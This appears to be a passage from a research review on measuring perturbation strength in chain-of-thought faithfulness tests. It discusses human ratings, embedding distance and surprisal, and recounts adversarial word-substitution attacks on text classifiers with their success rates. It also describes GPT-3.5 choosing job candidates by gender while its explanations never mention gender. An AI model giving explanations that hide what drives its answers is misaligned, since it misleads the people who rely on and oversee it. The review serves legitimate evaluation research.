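Calibrating perturbations by their effect is circular when the effect is measured on the model under test. Suppose edits to the chain of thought flip a model's answer in 20% of cases and edits to the question flip it in 60%. An evaluator who defines strength as the flip rate will conclude that the question edits are stronger, weaken them until they also flip 20% of answers, and report that the model responds equally to both. The matching guarantees this result for any model. The original gap could mean that the question edits were stronger or that the model depends more on the question, and this procedure cannot distinguish the two.

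The half-distortion avoids the problem because pixel error measures the size of a change without reference to any model. Researchers fix the accuracy loss in advance and report the size of the change that produces it. Text has no equally accepted measure of size, so an evaluator who fixes the flip rate has no independent measurement left to report.

Kang and colleagues measure strength with separate reference models, so the tested model's own response does not influence the scale. They recommend using the accuracies of their specially trained ResNet-50s even when the tested model has a different architecture. Tutek and colleagues' efficacy measure for unlearning does come from the tested model, but it uses the probability of the erased step instead of the final answer.

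An evaluator of language models could try the same approach by giving each edit to several reference models and using their average flip rate as the edit's strength. This would reduce the circularity, but the tested model's flip rate would show only whether it is more or less sensitive than the others, not whether its sensitivity is appropriate. If all the models largely ignored their chains of thought, even an edit that overturned the reasoning would flip few answers. The edit would count as weak, and the tested model's failure to respond would look correct because the reference models share the same fault.

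### Using human ratings to set the threshold

Human ratings provide a standard that does not depend on any model's response. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used them in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* to re-examine two attacks on text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its label, but their thresholds for rejecting dissimilar replacements were lenient. In one film review, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive. This counted as a successful attack, although the edit had arguably made the review more favourable.

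The researchers recruited online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare the original and altered passages. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each of 100 examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed as a minimum.

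They then used ratings to choose stricter thresholds. Based on raters' judgments of word pairs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, up from TextFooler's 0.5. With this rule in place, they generated 100 examples at each of five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each example. They chose 0.98, at which raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker, then reran TextFooler's search against classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018.

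| Dataset | Meaning preserved, old thresholds (1–5) | Meaning preserved, new thresholds (1–5) | Attack success, old (%) | Attack success, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
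| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Much of the classifiers' apparent weakness seems to have come from edits that changed the meaning, though the strict thresholds presumably also ruled out some harmless replacements. Removing the word threshold had the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on the Movie Review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

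Applying equal thresholds also reversed a published ranking, much as in the invented example of pooled flip rates. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack but used more lenient rules. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both search methods on 1,000 Movie Review sentences, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the lenient rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. The gap under the strict rules is small for a sample of this size, but neither comparison supports the original ranking.

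Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Even at the chosen threshold, only 5.6 of the ten raters on average picked the most popular of the five scores. The wording of the question also affected the ratings. When the researchers asked how similar two passages were, raters tended to give high scores to passages that shared many words, even if their meanings differed.

Adjusting a threshold also cannot fix a poor measure of similarity. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) concluded that up to 70% of the examples generated by such attacks should be discarded because the meaning changes. They blamed the embeddings used to measure similarity. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so a model that learns from context can give "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" similar embeddings. They built an alternative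 from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. Judging by five annotators' ratings, using it produced 1.2 to 5.1 times as many attacks that fooled the target classifier and kept the meaning.

These success rates are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from classifiers much smaller than current language models. The methods are still in use. Maloyan applies embedding distance to large language models, and Le and colleagues use human ratings as the standard for edits to both the question and the chain of thought. But a threshold for preserved meaning is not enough for their purpose, because it can identify paraphrases but can't distinguish a change of meaning that is irrelevant to the answer from one that overturns the reasoning.

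### Indirect controls in tests of explanations

Researchers testing chains of thought and other model explanations have mostly controlled perturbation strength indirectly, by choosing what to alter or where the replacement text comes from.

The simplest control is the number or position of the altered steps. When Lanham and colleagues planted a mistake early in a chain, the model had to regenerate more of the chain, and their AOC figure averages over these positions. Le and colleagues interpret this as treating the number of altered steps as a rough measure of strength, but one wrong step does far more damage in the television problem than in the sandals chain. The measure can't distinguish between altered chains in Tutek and colleagues' version of the test, because each has exactly one altered step. It also can't be applied to questions, which have no reasoning steps.

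In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) alter concepts in the question. In their example, GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills but never gender.

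Their method automates this comparison. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept *C* is the average shift in the tested model's answers,

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

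where 𝒞′ is the set of alternative values, *Y* is the answer, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, with 0 meaning no difference. For the gender swap, the raw percentages give about 0.42 (using natural logarithms). The researchers then correlate the effects of the concepts with how often the model's explanations imply that each one mattered. A high correlation means that the explanations are faithful. In the nursing example, gender has a large effect and is never mentioned, which counts against the model.

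This measure comes from the tested model's own answers. It is not circular here, because the goal is to test whether the effects it measures match the explanations, but it would be circular as a measure of perturbation strength in a flip test.

Le and colleagues note that the explanation could be a guide to strength, since changing a concept that is important in the explanation should disrupt the reasoning more. By that standard the gender swap is weak, which seems right because nothing in the stated reasoning depends on gender, so the answer should have stayed the same. But the standard accounts only for which concept changed, not how much or in which direction. Changing a candidate's age from 54 to 53 would count the same as changing it to 22. In the feathers and nails example, volume is central to the model's reasoning, yet doubling the volume of nails strengthens the case for the original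 answer. The approach is also hard to apply to a chain of thought, where a planted error such as "snow is warm" may not correspond to any concept in the question. Le and colleagues suggest rating edits to important and unimportant concepts to check whether edits to important ones are stronger.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) prompt GPT-4 to write an alternative question with a different answer, then replace the original chain of thought with the reasoning for that question. For example, a question about wearing sandals in snow might become one about wearing them on a beach. The tested model would then read the reasoning about the beach before answering the question about snow.

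Le and colleagues expect replaced chains to be strong perturbations, because the entire argument leads to a different answer. They are useful for testing whether a model responds to its reasoning, but not whether it keeps its answer when a change is negligible. For their own study, Le and colleagues preferred the add-mistake test, which they expected to produce a wider range of changes. A replaced chain may also be recognizable as belonging to another question, so a model that keeps its answer may have been right to ignore the chain.

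The strength of these chains also depends on whether the writing model followed the prompt. It might write a question whose answer is unchanged or is not among the original options. Two more papers use generated counterfactuals but collect more information about reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) has the writing model explain the flaw it put into the reasoning. This makes the change easier to inspect, but someone must still judge its size. *CASE* (2026) uses one prompt to generate a counterfactual question "that would yield a different answer" and another to check whether a chain of reasoning supports a predicted answer. An evaluator could use the second prompt on altered chains before the test to find out which option each one supports.

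## What counts as a strong perturbation, and do people agree on it?

Le and colleagues wanted a scale that a person could apply by reading an altered question or chain of thought, without seeing how the tested model responded. They define perturbation strength by how far a change interferes with the original reasoning path and how far it shifts support from the original answer to another option. The reasoning path is whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. A change can interfere with it by contradicting a step, removing a premise the argument needs, or altering how one step depends on another.

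### The four levels

| Strength | What the change does to the argument | What a self-consistent model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves it intact, because the meaning is the same or because the new meaning makes no difference | Keep its answer |
| 1 | May touch it slightly, but does not remove or reverse the support for any option | Keep its answer, or at least have no reason to change it |
| 2 | Clearly weakens, removes or reverses the support for an option, without clearly supporting another one on the list | No firm expectation |
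| 3 | Clearly moves support to another option on the list and leaves little for the original | Switch to the other option |

Annotators who are unsure between two levels must choose the lower one. If an edit strongly supports a new option but the original still has very strong support, they rate the edit 2. When an edit introduces a person or thing that the chain never mentioned, they may look up the facts with a search engine.

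The rule about doubtful cases should keep doubtful edits out of level 3, which helps an evaluator test whether a model responds to strong changes. But it also moves them down into levels 0 and 1, so it tends to increase the share of edits that count as weak.

### Two worked examples

The question in the first example is what happens to bacon left too long on a hot stove top. The options are cooked perfectly (A), bacteria laden (B), blackened (C) and raw (D). In the model's original chain of thought, bacon is a meat, it will overcook, and overcooking can lead to the growth of bacteria, so the answer is B. The altered chain changes "meat" to "vegetable". Out of context this is a large change of meaning, but the argument is about overcooking and works the same way for a vegetable. Under the criteria, this edit alone would score 0.

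Le and colleagues give the whole altered chain a 1 because its last step also changed. That step still names option B but now describes it as "it will be cooked perfectly", which is the text of option A. They reason that the option letter is unchanged and the earlier steps still lead to the original answer. Another reader might reasonably give the chain a 2 because its conclusion now names one option and describes another.

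The model's original answer was also wrong, because the bacon would blacken. The scale measures how far an edit departs from the model's own argument, whether or not that argument is sound. An edit that corrected the reasoning so that it clearly supported C could therefore get a 3 without introducing any mistake.

In the second example, a student mixes 25 grams of salt into 1,000 grams of water, and the model must find the mass of the mixture. The options are 975, 1,000, 1,025 and 2,500 grams. The chain of thought adds the two masses to get 1,025 grams. The edit changes the water to 500 grams, so the same method gives 525 grams, which is not an option. The edit gets a 2 because it removes support for the original answer without supporting another option.

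If the edit had changed the water to 975 grams, the total would have been 1,000 grams, which is one of the options, and the edit would have scored a 3. Removing 25 grams of water would then count as a stronger perturbation than removing 500.

### The human ratings

To test automatic measures of perturbation strength, Le and colleagues needed examples at every level. Tutek and colleagues' altered chains were mostly weak perturbations and included no paraphrases, so Le and colleagues built a more varied set.

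1. They drew 24 questions at random from each of the four datasets, 96 in all, and divided them equally among the four models that had written the chains.
2. For each chain, they picked at random how many steps to alter, from none to all of them.
3. If the number was zero, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every step. Otherwise they swapped in that many of the existing mistaken steps.
4. For each question, GPT-4o-mini also read the options and the original chain and wrote a new version of the question with at least one mistake.

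This produced 96 altered chains and 96 altered questions. These chains are more heavily edited than the single-mistake chains in the flip test. A five-step chain gets two or more mistakes two-thirds of the time. Good agreement on the varied set therefore may not carry over to the chains whose flips Le and colleagues later counted.

A primary annotator rated all 192 items, and Le and colleagues use these ratings as the correct answers when they evaluate automatic measures. A second annotator, with a PhD-level background, independently rated 18 of the chains and 18 of the questions, using the same guidelines plus an explained example of each level for each dataset. The examples came from the same 96 questions, so they probably conveyed the primary annotator's habits as well as the rules. The comparison shows how well a second person can learn to apply the scale, but it is weaker evidence that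 two people would reach the same ratings from the written criteria alone.

### Linear weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that both annotators rate the same. But this treats a 0 against a 3 as no worse than a 2 against a 3, and some matches will happen by luck. Linear weighted kappa corrects for both problems:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} |j-k|\,p_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} |j-k|\,p_{j\cdot}\,p_{\cdot k}}$$

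Here *p*<sub>jk</sub> is the share of items that the first annotator rates *j* and the second rates *k*, *p*<sub>j·</sub> is the share that the first rates *j*, and *p*<sub>·k</sub> is the share that the second rates *k*. The top of the fraction is the average gap between the two annotators' ratings. The bottom is the average gap we would expect if we randomly shuffled each annotator's ratings across the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

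Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, describe two experts who classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts agreed on 23 recordings and were one category apart on the other ten, an average gap of 0.30 categories. One expert used the three categories 10, 11 and 12 times, and the other used them 14, 13 and 6 times. Random ratings with the same counts would have an average gap of 0.88 categories, so kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.88, or 0.66.

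The two annotators of perturbation strength had these kappas:

| | All 18 items | Primary annotator's rating was 0 or 3 | Primary annotator's rating was 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.750 |
| Altered chains | 0.649 | 0.830 | 0.192 |

Le and colleagues describe overall agreement as near-perfect for questions and substantial for chains, and conclude that the guidelines are reliable. They cite McHugh's *Interrater reliability* (2012), but she considers those labels too lenient. By her stricter table, 0.855 is strong agreement, 0.649 is moderate and 0.192 is none.

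### What 18 items can support

McHugh advises using at least 30 comparisons. With 18, a few ratings can change kappa substantially. If both annotators spread their ratings evenly over the four levels, the average gap expected by chance is 1.25 levels. The kappa of 0.855 for questions then corresponds to about three one-level disagreements among the 18 items, and the kappa of 0.649 for chains to about eight. The difference may therefore be only about five ratings, which is too few to establish that chains are harder to rate.

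Le and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a physiotherapy study suggests how wide they would be. In *Intertester and intratester reliability of movement control tests on the hip*, two testers assessed 30 patients, and a weighted kappa of 0.66 had a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.86. With 18 items, a similar interval would be about 30% wider, so the true agreement for chains could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Vanbelle and colleagues planned for six observers and 60 recordings to keep the interval's total width within 0.20. They used a different weighting and a three-level scale, but 18 items and two annotators clearly fall far short of that precision.

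Larger samples are feasible for judgments of this kind. Jia and Mu had two annotators label 500 continuations by what the model did with a planted error, with a kappa of 0.927 (interval 0.886 to 0.964). The annotators agreed perfectly on the simpler question of whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians identified the faulty steps in 1,000 medical chains of thought that contained deliberate errors, with a kappa of 0.691 (interval 0.669 to 0.713). The tasks differ too much to compare the kappas directly, but the physicians' result suggests that even experts disagree fairly often about damage to an argument.

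Le and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 chains the figure of 0.192 covers, and it would be low even if the annotators' ratings were seldom far apart. It includes only chains that the primary annotator rated 1 or 2, so the items are all much alike. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa can then be close to zero despite good agreement, because random ratings would also be close together.

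Suppose the first annotator rates four of nine such chains 1 and the other five 2. The second annotator agrees on four and rates the other five one level higher (three of the 1s and two of the 2s). The annotators are never more than one level apart, but kappa is only 0.18. If the nine chains were spread evenly over the whole scale, the same five disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.56.

The selection effect probably doesn't explain everything. If nine chains were split evenly between 0s and 3s, a kappa of 0.830 would correspond to only about two levels of disagreement in total. The altered questions had a kappa of 0.750 for the middle levels, although the same selection applied to them. The difference may arise because an altered question usually has one new fact, which the annotator can follow through the original argument, as in the saltwater example. An altered chain often contradicts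 itself, like the bacon chain, and the annotator must decide which statements to give more weight.

### Disagreements in one direction

The second annotator tended to give a 2 where the primary annotator had given a 1, and a 3 where the primary annotator had given a 2. This looks more like a different threshold than random error. Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021), in *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, describe a similar pattern between two radiologists who classified 85 breast X-rays. The first radiologist put 29 in the "suspected cancer" category and the second put 16. The second classified nine of those 29 as benign. Linear weighted kappa was 0.568, and Tran and colleagues calculate that it would have been 0.661 if the first radiologist had also called those nine benign.

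Where annotators set the thresholds between strength levels affects the results as well as the kappa. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 determines which edits count as weak, and the boundary between 2 and 3 determines which count as strong. An evaluator who rated edits as the second annotator did would report fewer weak chains and more strong ones. The strong group would then include edits that only remove support for the original answer, and a model that kept its answer after such an edit would appear less responsive than it was. The flip rate at level 0 should be less sensitive to the thresholds, since most of the disagreements Le and colleagues describe are at higher levels.

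With so few items, we can be fairly confident only that a trained second reader can usually distinguish edits that leave an argument intact from edits that redirect it. That is enough for a rough comparison of the two extremes, but we can't treat the primary annotator's 1s and 2s as settled, even though they are part of the standard for judging automatic measures.

### What the definition builds in

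Because strength depends on the written reasoning, the same edit can have different strengths for different models. In the feathers and nails example, doubling the nails got a 0 because the original chain relied on density. Suppose another model had reasoned, wrongly, that equal volumes have equal masses, and chosen the option that the two samples have the same mass. By that reasoning, two litres of nails must have more mass than one litre of feathers. That is another option on the list, so the same edit would get a 3. An evaluator therefore can't rate a set of altered questions once and reuse the ratings for every model.

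A perturbation's strength rating also depends on the answer options. Adding 525 grams to the options in the saltwater question would change the rating from 2 to 3, even with the same question and chain. On a yes-or-no question, an argument against one answer is often an argument for the other, so a rating of 2 is less likely. Datasets with different numbers of options may therefore have different mixes of ratings even if the edits do similar damage to the reasoning. Open-ended questions have no list of options, so an evaluator would have to redefine the boundary between 2 and 3.

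The levels are ordered, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Going from 0 to 1 leaves the support for every option essentially in place, whereas going from 2 to 3 gives the model a reason to choose a particular new answer. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the numbers on such scales are only labels and that any distance between them is arbitrary. Linear weighted kappa nevertheless counts every one-level disagreement equally. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of a scale for rating how hospital staff interact with patients, rejects that assumption for its scale and uses weights that depend on which categories the raters confused. An evaluator of perturbations could similarly give more weight to confusing 2 with 3 than to confusing 0 with 1.

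Average strength is misleading for the same reason. A test with equal numbers of 0s and 3s has the same average strength, 1.5, as a test with equal numbers of 1s and 2s. In the first test, a self-consistent model should change its answer half the time. In the second, the model has no reason to change its answer after the 1s, and the scale sets no firm expectation for the 2s.

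## Can embedding distance or token probability measure strength?

Rating by hand takes too long for a full flip test. The 96 questions that Le and colleagues sampled came with 453 single-mistake chains, and at that rate all of Tutek and colleagues' data would have around 17,000. Le and colleagues therefore compared three automatic measures with the human ratings. One was a language model prompted as a judge. The other two were the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, and the change in the average probability that a language model gives to their tokens. Neither of these two simpler measures had a useful relationship with the human ratings.

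### Distance between embeddings

Le and colleagues computed embeddings with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small free model that produces 384 numbers for each token and averages them over the text. They chose it because it performs well for its size and costs little to run. For an original text with embedding *a* and an altered text with embedding *b*,

$$\text{cosine distance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

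Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with the original text at (3, 4) and an altered text at (4, 3). The products of the matching coordinates add up to 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04. A second altered text at (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and a distance of 1. Le and colleagues treated a larger distance as a stronger perturbation, so by their measure the second edit would be much stronger than the first.

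Sixteen of the 96 questions served as worked examples, and the measures were tested on the other 80. The Pearson correlation between cosine distance and the human ratings was −0.056 for altered chains and −0.096 for altered questions. The Spearman correlations, which compare only rank order, were −0.089 and −0.098. With 80 items, the 95% interval around a correlation this small extends about 0.22 in each direction, so a weak positive relationship is possible. But even at the upper end of the interval, distance would explain less than 3% of the variation in the ratings.

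### Small edits that reverse the meaning

One problem is that embeddings depend heavily on wording, and the mistakes in the add-mistake test often change only a few words. For example, a mistake might change snow from cold to warm, 24% to 20%, or Eminem from good at rapping and bad at mathematics to the reverse. Embedding models have trouble with opposites, numbers and swapped roles.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedding models on altered sentences. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and writes a new sentence from it. For example, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers checked whether each model placed the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The table shows how often the models failed.

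| Change to the sentence | Altered sentence at least as close as the paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 30.96 |
| Add a negation | 29.17 |
| Swap two roles | 20.84 |
| Remove a detail | 10.33 |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 8.69 |

The models got most of these comparisons right, so embeddings do carry some information about negation, but accuracy depended on the paraphrase. The model all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a close relative of the one Le and colleagues used, scored 0.92 when the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, but only 0.56 when ChatGPT had reworded the sentences more freely. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80 on the freer paraphrases. Those paraphrases are probably the better guide here, since Le and colleagues' paraphrases also came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

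In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness with numbers. They tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text, where 2% growth and 20% growth mean very different things. The models generally captured such details poorly.

Reversing a word's meaning changes the embedding even less in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars. Adding "very well" to "may be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98, so the negation counts as the smaller change. A chain of thought is usually longer still, so one wrong word should move the averaged embedding very little.

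Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why embedding distance can be larger for a faithful restatement of an instruction than for its reversal. A reversal usually changes only a word or two, whereas a restatement replaces most of the words. When "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug" in one clinical instruction, the cosine similarity was 0.96. Frias compared reversals with full restatements of 20 short texts, using nine embedding set-ups. The restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. On the strength scale, a restatement gets a 0 and a reversal may get a 3, so cosine distance would rank them backwards.

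Frias also audited a working tool that flags a rewritten instruction if its distance from the original exceeds 0.4. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Their distances were all below 0.17, and those of 15 faithful rewrites fell in the same range. Frias reports AUROC, here the probability that a faithful rewrite lies closer to the original than an unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Changes of quantity were among the worst cases, with AUROCs of 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, so faithful rewrites usually lay farther from the original than unfaithful ones. For negations, the AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.44.

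Le and colleagues' sample should have the same problem, because the chains rated 0 include some that GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased in full. Yet the correlation for chains was close to zero instead of strongly negative. One plausible reason is that many of the other chains contained several mistakes. More mistakes tend to increase both distance and strength, which would offset the paraphrases' effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the altered questions included no deliberate paraphrases and their correlation was also close to zero.

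### The context that cosine distance leaves out

Even an embedding model that handled negation and numbers perfectly would not measure strength, because cosine distance depends only on the two versions of the altered text, while strength also depends on the answer options and the rest of the argument. For example, changing bacon from a meat to a vegetable changes the meaning a lot, but that change alone has a strength of 0.

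Adding "525 grams" to the answer options for the saltwater question, or changing the argument for the feathers and nails answer, changes an edit's strength but not the embedding distance between the original and edited questions. A better embedding model can't solve this if it receives only those two questions.

### Distance inside the tested model

Another approach is to measure the size of a change inside the tested model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, do this for changes to the prompt. They represent the prompt as a vector *x* and a perturbation as a shift δ. Each reasoning step produces a new internal state from the previous state and the prompt, *h*<sub>k</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>k−1</sub>, *x*). They assume that *f* is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs:

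$$\text{change in output} \;\le\; \gamma \times \text{change in state} \;+\; C \times \text{change in prompt}$$

Applying this inequality at each of *K* steps gives a limit on how far the final state can move,

$$\text{change in final state} \;\le\; \left[\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^K\left(\frac{C}{1-\gamma} - A\right)\right] \times \|\delta\|$$

where *A* is the largest possible ratio of the change after the first step to the size of the shift. If γ is below 1, the multiplier approaches *C*/(1 − γ) as the chain gets longer. With γ = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2, for example, a shift of length 1 can move the final state by at most 0.4. If the answer is safe as long as the state moves by no more than 0.1, then any shift up to a length of 0.25 is safe.

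Wang and colleagues conclude that longer chains of thought dampen perturbations. Answers varied less with longer chains in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't seem to imply dampening. The first step starts from the same empty state with or without the perturbation, so *A* can't exceed *C*. The multiplier therefore rises towards its limit as steps are added.

The bound has a more basic limitation as a measure of strength, because it guarantees only that a small enough shift will not change the answer. A larger shift may or may not change it. The formula uses only the length of the shift, so a rewording and a reversal that produce equally long shifts have the same limit. The bound also describes how far the model could move, while a strength rating describes whether the perturbation gives it a reason to move.

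The experiments have a similar limitation. For each question, the researchers tried between 11 and 29 alternative prompts generated by optimisation programs. They measured how widely the prompts were spread in the tested model's embedding layer, which gives each token a vector before the model relates the tokens to one another. Across four models and three datasets, this spread correlated at 0.619 with how varied the answers were.

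However, rewording the instruction to solve a problem doesn't change the problem, so nearly all these perturbations would have a strength of 0. The correlation suggests that bigger rewordings cause more unjustified answer changes. This matters for robust self-consistency, but it doesn't show that distance can separate a rewording from a change to the argument. Some of the correlation may also reflect differences between the models, since Llama2-7b's answers varied at least twice as much as Qwen3-8b's on every dataset.

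### Change in surprisal

Le and colleagues' other simple measure uses token probabilities. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the mean surprisal and the measured change are

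$$h(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_{<i}), \qquad \Delta h = |h(x) - h(x')|$$

The probabilities come from GPT-2, a small open model from 2019 that researchers often use for this purpose. Because GPT-2 is not the tested model, the measure avoids circularly defining strength by the tested model's own response.

Change in surprisal did no better than cosine distance. The Pearson correlation was 0.066 for altered questions and −0.283 for altered chains, and the Spearman correlations were 0.047 and −0.156. For chains, larger changes in surprisal went with weaker perturbations, the opposite of what a measure of strength should show. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation for chains is about −0.47 to −0.07, so this is probably not chance.

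Averaging can hide a large change. Suppose four tokens have surprisals of 2, 4, 3 and 3 bits before an edit and 2, 7, 2 and 1 bits after it. The second token is now much less expected, but both sets average 3 bits, so the measured change is zero. This could happen when an unusual word makes the words after it easier to predict.

The average also gives more weight to edits that affect many tokens. In a chain of four equally long steps, a mistake that raises one step's surprisal by 2 bits per token raises the chain's average by 0.5 bits. A harmless paraphrase that raises every step's surprisal by 1 bit per token raises the average by 1 bit, so it counts as twice as strong as the mistake.

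Le and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The change in surprisal was especially high for chains rated 0, which were typically full paraphrases. The researchers attribute the negative correlation mainly to these chains, reasoning that changing more tokens produces a larger total change in probability. This explanation holds only if most of the changes go in the same direction, because otherwise they would cancel out in the mean. They probably do, since a model tends to write predictable text and a paraphrase has to avoid some of the most predictable wording.

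The negative correlation therefore comes partly from how Le and colleagues built their sample, in which a five-step chain had a one-in-six chance of a full paraphrase. The single-mistake chains in the flip test include no deliberate paraphrases, so we expect a correlation closer to zero there, as with the altered questions. The measure would still be useless for sorting these chains.

Another problem is that surprisal measures how unusual a text is, which has little to do with the answer it supports. "Snow is warm" is unusual but barely affects the argument about sandals. In a saltwater question with 975 grams of water, a different option is correct, even though the wording is ordinary.

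### The tested model's response

It is easy to confuse the strength of a perturbation with its impact, which is how much the tested model's answer changes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measure impact by total variation distance,

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

where *P* and *Q* are the model's probabilities for each answer *y* before and after the change. The distance is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the model goes from certainty in one answer to certainty in another. It also captures changes that a flip rate misses. If the probability of the original answer falls from 90% to 60% and the rest goes to other options, the distance is 0.3 even though the answer has not flipped.

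In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct classifies whether a text implies that a man is outdoors. The text describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. At first the model assigns a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text neither implies nor contradicts the statement. When the researchers describe the building as "greyish", the model assigns 93.8% to "entailment" instead. The impact is 0.94, but the building's colour has no bearing on where the man is, so the perturbation would have a strength of 0.

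In another example, a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement is that she is trying to have them enjoy a field trip. Changing "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy" changes the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", with an impact of 0.97. The new word is some reason to change the answer, because exultant students are rarely quiet. The two examples have almost the same impact, but only the first is clearly a failure of robust self-consistency.

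Total variation distance can therefore replace or supplement the flip in a flip test, but using it to measure strength would be circular. It may also add little to a count of flips. Siegel and colleagues compared two versions of a test of whether explanations mention the words that affect the answer, one based on flips and the other on total variation distance. Across their experiments, scores from the flip version accounted for 92% of the variance in scores from the other. The flip version also works on proprietary models whose providers don't reveal answer probabilities.

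### The case for simple measures

Le and colleagues tested only one embedding measure and one probability measure, using small models, so their results don't rule out other versions. The comparison with the judge was also uneven, because the judge received the question, the original chain, the rating criteria and four worked examples, whereas each formula received only two versions of one text. Some of the judge's advantage probably comes from this extra information, but the study can't show how much.

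Simple measures are also practical because they take almost no compute per text and give the same result every time. They don't depend on the wording of a prompt or on a company keeping a particular judge model available.

Some of Frias's results are encouraging too. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same proportion of words with the original, the two best embedding models separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. This suggests that embeddings contain information about meaning, but differences in wording usually obscure it.

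That information is hard to use, because the best threshold moved by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity depending on how many words the texts shared. Frias tried to correct for this with a formula that combined cosine similarity with word overlap. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful rewrites, was 75% on one set of instructions but 53% on a set from a separate writing session. Guessing would score 50%. The sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so both figures are rough. Still, an evaluator who checked the formula only on the first set would have thought it worked.

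### Measures that would use the context

A fairer test would compute simple measures using the question and the answer options, which Le and colleagues did not try. One way is to embed the chain and each option, then check whether an edit moves the chain closer to a different option. Negation would still cause problems. The original bacon chain says that the bacon "will not be cooked perfectly", which closely resembles the option it rejects, that the bacon will be cooked perfectly.

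Surprisal might work better if the evaluator measured it only in the steps after the edit. After "snow is warm", a step in which the wearer's feet get cold should become less probable. After an edit that makes bacon a vegetable, a step about overcooking should remain about as probable as before. This would detect some contradictions, but a contradiction does not necessarily support another option, so the sandals edit might score too high.

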